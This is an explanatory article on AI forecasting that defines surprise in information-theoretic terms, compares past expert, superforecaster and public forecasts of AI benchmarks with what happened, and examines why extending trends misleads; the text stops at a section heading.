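# Surprises to expect in AI over the next five to ten years, and why forecasters miss them

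## What counts as a surprise, and how its size is measured

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. Governments, investors and AI laboratories plan around these estimates, which have missed much of what happened in the past few years. In November 2026, an expert panel at Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes a report every five years, made this one of its twelve conclusions. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's statement that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be. If the current pace lasts, the next five years should surprise us just as much.

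The panel does not claim to know whether the pace will last. It also concludes that data and computing power are running short for scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more of both. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the twelve members, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, expect the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. They also warned that their report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

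Predicting a surprise is odd, because people who know that one is coming could change their forecasts now, and then it would no longer surprise them. It is odder still because the last miss was an underestimate, and anyone who expects to underestimate again should raise the estimate. According to the abstract of Wooldridge's talk on the report, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the talk addresses why the field's own insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, would go. Whether the panel's statement is coherent depends on what a surprise is, which requires defining some terms.

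### How forecasters state what they expect

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would arrive "pretty soon". That prediction can't be scored because "pretty soon" sets no deadline. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question that can be scored. It asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will each have reported a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 5% chance of this happening by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

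Each of those numbers is a probability forecast, which states how likely an event is by a given date. Nobody can score the forecasts until the question resolves, meaning its outcome is known. Forecasts also depend heavily on the question's exact wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The same survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The paper also notes that even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

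It is almost impossible to show that a single probability forecast was wrong. If an event with a 10% forecast happens, the forecaster may have been wrong, or this may have been one of the one-in-ten cases. A set of forecasts can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten of them happen. The check needs many resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of them among the main weaknesses of forecasts about highly capable AI. A forecaster can also be well calibrated but uninformative, by giving every question the long-run average for questions of its type.

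For dates and quantities, forecasters often give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. A 90% interval usually leaves a 5% chance on each side, so for the question about tiny companies, the median expert's interval would start at the end of 2027. An outcome outside the interval is a surprise by the forecaster's own standard. If a forecaster is calibrated, nine in ten of their 90% intervals contain the outcome.

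A median date and a most likely date are easy to confuse. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The most likely date is the single year with the highest probability, and it can come much earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 7% to 2031, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2031, and the forecaster thinks it 85% likely that 2027 will pass without the event. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-writers published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. In a note that November, quoted in the newsletter *AI Forecasting*, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A reader who took the year in the title for a median would have been too quick to call the scenario refuted.

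The people who make forecasts of AI fall into a few groups:

- AI researchers, who answer surveys in their thousands and whose trade is building AI, which is a different skill from forecasting it.
- Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.
- Users of prediction platforms such as Metaculus, where many people post probabilities and the site combines them.
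- Scenario writers, who work out one possible future in detail, as *AI 2027* does.
- Company leaders, who see unreleased models before anyone else and also have something to sell.

Some projects survey both experts and forecasters. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tracks each month the views of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and high-performing forecasters.

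### Three kinds of surprise

The simplest kind of surprise is an outcome that was among the possible answers to a forecasting question but that forecasters thought unlikely. Because the forecasts are on record, nearly everything researchers have measured about surprise in AI concerns this kind.

With an unlisted outcome, somebody did ask the question, but no forecaster listed what happened as a possible answer. Suppose forecasters predict which of four named companies will have the best model at the end of a year, and a fifth company wins. A careful forecaster leaves some probability for "something else", called the residual probability. The smaller it is, the worse the forecast scores when an unlisted outcome occurs.

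Some surprises are events that nobody had asked forecasters about. Sarma and colleagues describe an episode from January 2026 that appears to be an example. Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents as its users, caught public attention for a few days, until security researchers found exposed databases and discovered that people were directing most of the activity. Such events don't lower anyone's score, so a forecaster can have an excellent record and still have said nothing useful about what mattered most that year.

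What counts as a surprise depends partly on how broadly people word their questions. "Will an AI product cause a security scandal this year?" would have covered Moltbook, and a forecaster might have given it 95%. Moltbook would then not have counted as a surprise, even though few people answering the question would have had a social network for software agents in mind.

### Surprisal and entropy

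For an outcome that had a probability, there is a standard measure of how surprising it was. The surprisal of an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability *p* that the forecaster gave it:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

The unit of surprise is the bit. An outcome with a probability of 50%, such as a fair coin landing heads, carries one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. An outcome that was certain carries zero. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) traces the measure to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 and to work in statistical physics from 1961.

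AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' surprisal was therefore −log₂ 0.023, or 5.4 bits, slightly more than for five heads in a row, and the experts' was −log₂ 0.086, or 3.5 bits. The forecasts differed by only 6.3 percentage points, but the experts' surprisal was 1.9 bits lower because they had given the event nearly four times the probability. The same 6.3-point difference between forecasts of 50% and 56.3% would change the surprisal by only 0.17 bits.

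The formula also applies when an outcome the forecaster didn't list occurs. The surprisal is 4.3 bits if the forecaster reserved 5% for "something else" and 6.6 bits if they reserved 1%. If they reserved nothing, it is infinite, because they had in effect called the outcome impossible. The formula can't be used for an event on which nobody asked a question, because there is no *p*.

Bits add up when events are independent. Two unrelated events, each given a 10% probability, carry 3.3 bits each and 6.6 in total. If two events share a cause, the sum overstates the surprise, because the first event should already have raised the probability of the second. A forecaster who missed on four benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score AI models) because they underrated AI progress in general has made closer to one mistake than four.

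A forecaster can calculate how much surprisal to expect before the outcome is known. This expected surprisal, called the entropy of the forecast, is the sum of each possible outcome's surprisal multiplied by its probability. For a yes-or-no question, a 50% forecast has an entropy of one bit. A 10% forecast has an entropy of 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.47 bits. The event usually doesn't happen, which is hardly a surprise, but occasionally it does, which is a large one. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast had an entropy of only 0.16 bits.

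Comparing average surprisal with entropy over many questions shows whether someone's surprises were larger than they should have been. One outcome is not enough to tell, however surprising it is. In the earlier example of a hundred questions at 10%, if ten of the events happen, the average surprisal is 0.47 bits, equal to the entropy. If thirty happen, it is 1.10 bits, more than twice what the forecasts implied.

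*Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) objects that surprisal treats unlikely events as a stand-in for unexpected ones. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, for example, any particular result has a probability of about one in 14 million and so carries almost 24 bits of surprisal, but nobody is surprised by an ordinary draw. Comparing surprisal with entropy answers this objection, because the entropy of the draw is also almost 24 bits, so the surprisal is what people should expect. An AI benchmark score stated to two decimal places raises the same difficulty, and its surprisal in bits means little until someone has divided the possible scores into ranges that make a practical difference.

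A more basic difficulty is that surprise can mean either a failed prediction or a change in belief. Modirshanechi and colleagues, who compare eighteen mathematical definitions of surprise from brain research, begin with someone who expects sunshine, opens the curtains and sees snow. The surprise could be that the prediction was wrong, or that the weather forecast now deserves less trust. Surprisal measures only the failed prediction. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) measures the change in belief with a separate quantity, Bayesian surprise, which compares what someone believed before and after an observation.

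An event can have high surprisal but zero Bayesian surprise. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow AI progress over the next decade are equally likely. A laboratory fire with a 5% probability in either case would carry 4.3 bits of surprisal but leave the forecaster's view of AI progress unchanged. Now suppose a new model passes a test that it had a 90% chance of passing if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. The pass had an overall probability of 50%, so it carries only one bit of surprisal, but the forecaster's belief in fast progress should rise from 50% to 90%. Some of the most informative events in AI may also have had low surprisal. Surprisal is still the more practical measure for judging published forecasts because it can be calculated from the published probability alone. Calculating Bayesian surprise requires the forecaster's whole set of hypotheses, which hardly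 anyone publishes.

### Expecting a surprise without knowing its direction

A consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold next year, weighted by how likely each is. The forecaster can still expect next year's news to change their probability a lot, as long as the possible increases and decreases, weighted the same way, average out to zero.

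Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will be doing most AI research by 2030. A major test of AI research ability is due next year, and the forecaster gives a 25% chance of a strong result and a 75% chance of a weak one. A strong result would raise the forecast to 75%, and a weak one would lower it to 15%. The expected forecast after the test is 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 15% = 30%, the same as today's, so the expected change is zero. The expected size of the change, ignoring direction, is 0.25 × 45 + 0.75 × 15 = 22.5 percentage points.

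Now suppose the same forecaster says a weak result would leave the forecast at 30%. The average becomes (25% × 75%) + (75% × 30%), or about 41%. So 30% is too low, and the forecaster should raise the forecast to 41% before the test.

A forecast can have zero expected change and still be more likely to fall than to rise. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years, with the risk the same at every moment. After one year, there is about a 98% chance that it has not happened and the forecast for the remaining four years has fallen to 8%, and a 2% chance that it has happened and the forecast has jumped to 100%. Sceptics who hold such a forecast will feel slightly more confirmed in most years, which is consistent as long as they allowed for the jump.

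The AI100 statement can be read in two ways. If the panel meant that its members will underestimate AI again, they should raise their own forecasts until they think a miss in either direction would hurt their score equally. If they meant that the range of possible outcomes is wide, and that by 2031 the world will probably be far from any central estimate made in 2026, there is no contradiction. Their doubts about scaling fit the second reading better, since they allow for disappointment as well as another leap. The rule also applies only to a person's own beliefs, so someone can consistently think that other people's forecasts are too low.

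The rule holds for probabilities and averages but not for medians, and AI timelines are usually given as median dates. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that an event happens in 2028 and a 60% chance that it happens in 2040, the median is 2040. If next year's evidence settles the matter, the median will either drop by twelve years or stay where it is. The forecaster can therefore expect the median to fall, by 4.8 years on average, without any inconsistency. This means that a median date that keeps getting earlier is weak evidence of bad forecasting. A better check is whether the probability that a particular event happens by a fixed date keeps moving in the same direction, which is also the basis of the usual test for slow updating.

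## What forecasters expected of AI since 2016, and what happened

The superforecasters who gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance did so in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and subject experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of those questions had resolved by mid-2025.

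Three of the resolved questions were about scores on AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
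| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Surprisal averaged 3.7 bits for the superforecasters and 2.2 bits for the experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions.

Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate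 than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate. It is therefore hard to attribute the AI experts' better scores to knowledge of AI alone.

Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. The two groups both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not enough to beat the trend rule.

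"No change" did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. It would have done badly on MATH or MMLU. The result is a reason to be cautious about individual judgement in general, but not a reason to assume that AI will stop advancing.

### The expert panel's benchmark forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked for forecasts much more often since June 2025, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). *Introducing LEAP* lists them as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public added for comparison. For most quantities, panellists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, which form a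 50% prediction interval.

In the first survey, the panel forecast the best score on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score shown to them was 19%. The median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave similar figures, and the public expected 27%, 38% and 50% for the same dates.

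The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, well above the experts' median and just below their 75th percentile of 41.3%. But by September 2026 the best score had reached 94% (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The median expert had given only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030.

The panellists' written reasons help explain the miss. Some of those with low forecasts doubted that language models could ever do advanced mathematics, or thought the fastest progress was over. Those with high forecasts often looked at older benchmarks. One noted that scores on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024. This panellist thought FrontierMath scores might similarly reach 70% or 80% by 2028, but even that forecast was too slow.

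In the fourth survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

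A reader's comment on the institute's results makes this miss look less dramatic. The set held only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a combined total of three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but two more problems than the earlier combined total is weak evidence that the result came "five years early".

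By spring 2026 the panellists had plenty of evidence that they were underestimating AI, yet they did much the same again. They forecast the longest time horizon that the evaluation group METR would measure for any AI by the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, in this case 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

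The panel's questions outside benchmarks are often harder to score. For one, experts estimated what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed its wording after readers objected that the figure could not be a probability, because an expert who was 99% sure of that share and one who was only 51% sure would give the same answer.

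Another question was when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. It was still, in substance, the kind of restriction the experts had thought unlikely by 2028.

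### Forecasts by people who follow AI closely

People who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it have done better at forecasting benchmark scores. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. They were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

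| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |

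Two of the five median forecasts were almost exact, though the RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher. The Cybench forecast was furthest off, at 20 points too low. Epoch AI suspects that respondents ignored the existing trend and expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The OSWorld forecast was nearly 13 points too low against the corrected result. Epoch AI called it fairly close before making that correction, when the result stood at 66.3%.

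Respondents overestimated how high scores on SWE-bench Verified would go. They reasoned that companies train their models hard for this benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and is somewhat puzzled that scores stopped near 80%.

The expert panel also forecast the FrontierMath score for the same date, months after the survey respondents did. Its forecast was nearly ten points too low, while theirs was almost exact. Some of the difference may come from the starting figures, since the panel saw a best score of 19% and the survey eventually showed 24%. The respondents' belief that human-level AI was near probably does not explain the difference, because those who expected it after 2030 scored slightly better than the rest, though not by a statistically significant margin.

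The forecasters' record on questions other than benchmarks was mixed. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk and a 65% chance that it would raise its autonomy rating, and it raised both. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which it also did. They expected about half the revenue that the leading companies earned. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

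*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than any of these surveys, and it is the only detailed forecast that turned out to be too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast reality had moved compared with their own scenario on each measurable prediction. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, meaning that a year of progress in the scenario was taking about 18 months. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was 75%, or 16 months.

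That figure depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66% in February. Averaging over individual predictions from the same data gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.

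The forecasters graded their own forecast, which would be more worrying if they had concluded they were right. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so a pace below 100% is roughly what their medians implied.

### The survey that got it roughly right

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, emailed leading AI researchers and asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. About a fifth of them, 352 people, replied. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their median dates about seven years later and found that six were too early and six too late. Only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it hadn't.

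This is the best evidence against the view that experts always underestimate AI. The researchers underestimated AI in language and code but overestimated it in physical work and some games. AI transcribed speech, wrote simple Python programs and answered open-ended questions four or five years before their median forecast dates. It had not succeeded at folding laundry, doing telephone banking or beating the best StarCraft players by the median dates for those tasks.

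There are two reasons to discount the result, though. The researchers gave inconsistent answers to differently worded questions. When asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify images in a certain way, they said 2020, but when asked for the chance that it could do so by 2026, they also said 50%. Many milestones also had median dates in the late 2020s or beyond, so AI could not yet have been late to reach them when the forecasts were checked. The researchers' median date for AI proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, for example, was 2066, but AI has since done this about 40 years early.

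Grace's repeat of the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and about 740 respondents, gives a larger reason for doubt. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast date, eight of them outside the 90% range, and none came late. Poker, image grouping and simple Python programs were already within AI's reach when the survey went out, yet the researchers expected them to take years. ChatGPT reached five more milestones within about three months, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

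Alexander's explanation is that respondents were picking a time span that sounded reasonable, such as "about six years", more than working out a date. If so, the 2016 group was right because progress happened to come at about the time they had picked. The 2022 group gave much the same time spans and was badly wrong. The explanation fits the figures, but it is hard to prove from two surveys with mostly different respondents.

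### Whose forecasts came closest

Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the expert panel, looked back in October 2026 over 18 months of forecasts and ranked the groups that made them. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months mostly took six to 18 months. Three of Todd's own forecasts landed within his stated ranges, and the two that missed were much too slow.

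The general direction is hard to dispute, but the ranking is weaker because it draws on only a handful of questions, chiefly FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon, revenue and the share of work done with AI. Epoch AI notes that scores on several such benchmarks rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability, so the misses on mathematics, coding and time horizons shouldn't count as three separate mistakes.

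All of this evidence comes from a single period of fast progress. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend held. When progress is fast, ranking forecasters by accuracy gives much the same order as ranking them by optimism. The climate results from the 2022 tournament show that the order can reverse when progress is slow.

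It is especially uncertain whether superforecasters or experts are more accurate about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were clearly further off. On FrontierMath in 2025, the two groups gave similar answers. By spring 2026, the superforecasters were slightly ahead of the experts on time horizons, and they expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. "Experts" is also a loose category. Todd himself cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, some 28 years too late.

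The verdict on company leaders depends most on which statements are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of olympiad gold had come true. The four misses were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by then, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's old claim that radiologists would become obsolete.

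Todd and the Ledger could score the same prediction differently. If a leader says that something will happen by the end of 2025 and it happens the following June, the Ledger records a miss and Todd records a six-month delay. The five settled predictions are also a poor sample, because they are few and were chosen for being loud. Many of the boldest predictions are not due yet. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Amodei saying in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things, and Altman saying that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during Donald Trump's current term.

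### Which errors ran in one direction

The consistent error since 2022 has been to underestimate AI progress on tests of mathematics, coding and language. Broad groups of experts, superforecasters and the public made this error on all four AI questions in the tournament and on each of the panel's benchmark questions described here, and the 2022 researchers made it on every milestone that Alexander could score. Most forecasts of the leading companies' revenue were also too low.

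Other errors have gone in both directions or been small. Close followers of AI were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-benchVerified. *AI 2027* also expected too much on that benchmark. The 2016 researchers were too optimistic about laundry and StarCraft, and the survey respondents overestimated how much the public would care. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

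Forecasters whose estimates resemble the panel's should probably raise their estimates of what AI will score on tests it can take at a computer. The same correction would have worsened forecasts made in 2016 about household robots and in 2025 about public concern over AI, because those were already too high.

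## Why extending a trend goes wrong

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. But anyone who uses this rule still has to choose a quantity to follow, a scale to plot it on, a starting point and a slope. Two people can make reasonable choices from the same data and produce forecasts more than thirty percentage points apart.

The choice of which trend to extend matters because measures of AI progress move at different speeds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later. In its review of the 2025 forecasting survey, Epoch AI thinks the results largely support this, with revenue as a possible exception.

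A benchmark score can also rise without any gain in the ability people care about. FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so a model gets full credit for a correct guess based on an informal argument. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one of the hardest problems by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

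### Underestimating compound growth

People who extend a compounding trend by eye usually guess too low. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people numbers that grew by a constant factor and asked them to continue the series. Nine in ten gave an answer less than half the correct one.

Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, illustrated the problem with the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series reaches 22,026. People tend to multiply, but by too small a number. If the true multiplier is e^*b*, they behave as if it were α × e^(β*b*). α is usually near 1, and β is about 0.2 when people see a table of numbers and 0.04 when they see a graph. In this series *b* is 1, so someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 at each step and predicts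 about 400.

More data can make people underestimate exponential growth even more. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curves. Estimates from seven points were about a third as high as estimates from three. Their explanation is that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same curve is shown with more points. If that carries over to AI, someone who reads about every new model may underestimate the trend more than someone who checks once a year.

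Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and takes it as a reminder that even experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth. But experiments during the coronavirus pandemic reproduced the study's finding. *Intuition and exponential growth* describes one in which people estimated how many cases a disease would cause if cases grew by 26% a day. The median answer was 15,000, and the correct one was about a million. Another group was told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, and their median answer was 256,000.

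People's forecasts also depend on how the trend is graphed. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. On a logarithmic axis, where steady exponential growth looks like a straight line, the estimates were about right for the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day. Estimates were furthest off on an ordinary axis that ran up to 10,000 cases, because the early growth looked almost flat.

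People can know about the bias and still show it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the people asked to estimate case numbers expected others to guess too low, and then most of them guessed too low themselves.

These experiments explain the public's forecasts of AI better than they explain experts' forecasts. One allowed participants 20 seconds per problem (Wagenaar and Timmers), and another told students to use intuition rather than formal rules (Timmers and Wagenaar). Professional forecasters have spreadsheets, but a spreadsheet can extend either a straight line or a curve, so the forecaster still has to choose the scale.

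### Projecting a benchmark score

In 2025 Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. He later said his forecast was wrong partly because he hadn't fully appreciated what steady progress looks like at low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

Progress can be measured in doublings when scores are low, but a score of 60% can't double, so log-odds are a better measure across both low scores and high ones. The log-odds of a score *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. On this scale, the steps from 2% to 4%, from 50% to 67% and from 90% to 95% are all about the same size.

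Steady progress on a benchmark should look roughly like a straight line when scores are plotted in log-odds. Suppose a benchmark has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. If a model family improves at a constant rate, its score will rise slowly as it solves the easy problems, quickly through the medium ones, and slowly again through the hardest. Plotting this S-shaped curve in log-odds turns it into a straight line, or close to one, depending on how the difficulties are spread.

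Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on the scale used to extend the trend. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% in late 2025. A straight line adds 38 points a year, which gives 69% nine months later, in September 2026. In log-odds, the score rose from −3.89 to −0.41, a gain of 3.49 in a year. Another nine months at that rate adds 2.62, for a total of 2.21, or 90%. The actual score was 94%.

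The starting point matters even more. In December 2024, within about a month of the benchmark's release, OpenAI reported a score of roughly 24% for its o3 model. Progress over the following year was much slower when measured from that score.

| Starting score | Straight line to September 2026 | Log-odds line to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, late 2024 | 69% | 90% |
| 24%, o3, December 2024 | 52% | 54% |

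With the later start, changing the scale makes almost no difference. Forecasters in the 2025 survey reacted strongly to o3. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual score before o3 appeared and about 10% above that score afterwards. The review's writer had expected more than 50% by the end of 2025, thought even 75% defensible, and now attributes that forecast partly to reading too much into o3.

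The match between 90% and 94% is also less impressive than it looks, because the scores come from different versions of the test. OpenAI ran o3 itself, and Epoch AI's best result for that model was about 18.7%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests OpenAI may have used more computing power, better supporting software or a set of 180 problems instead of 290. In November 2025 Epoch AI also gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem.

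The largest change came on 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed five more, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all of those errors had made the official answer wrong, even a perfect model could not have scored much above 57% on the old version. Some errors probably left the official answer correct, so the ceiling was probably higher, but scores might never have reached a projected 90% without the corrections.

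The old version has one later score to check the lines against. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53, or about 50% overall. That falls between the two log-odds lines, since by then the one starting from 2% had reached roughly 55% and the one starting from o3 about 43%. A good part of the rise from 50% to 94% over the next six months may therefore have come from improvements to the problems rather than to the models.

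The same errors affected Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single attempt and 46% in at least one of 32 attempts, and each doubling of attempts added less than the one before. All the models together had solved 57%. As the title indicates, the estimate covered only models that already existed, not their successors.

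Extrapolating in log-odds also assumes that scores can approach 100%. Forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but it stopped near 81%. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, and the models it has tested have together solved 87% of the problems. A forecaster who thinks the real ceiling is *c* can instead use the logarithm of *p*/(*c* − *p*), where *p* is the score. The projection then levels off near *c*, but the forecaster has to predict *c* as well.

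### When the slope changes

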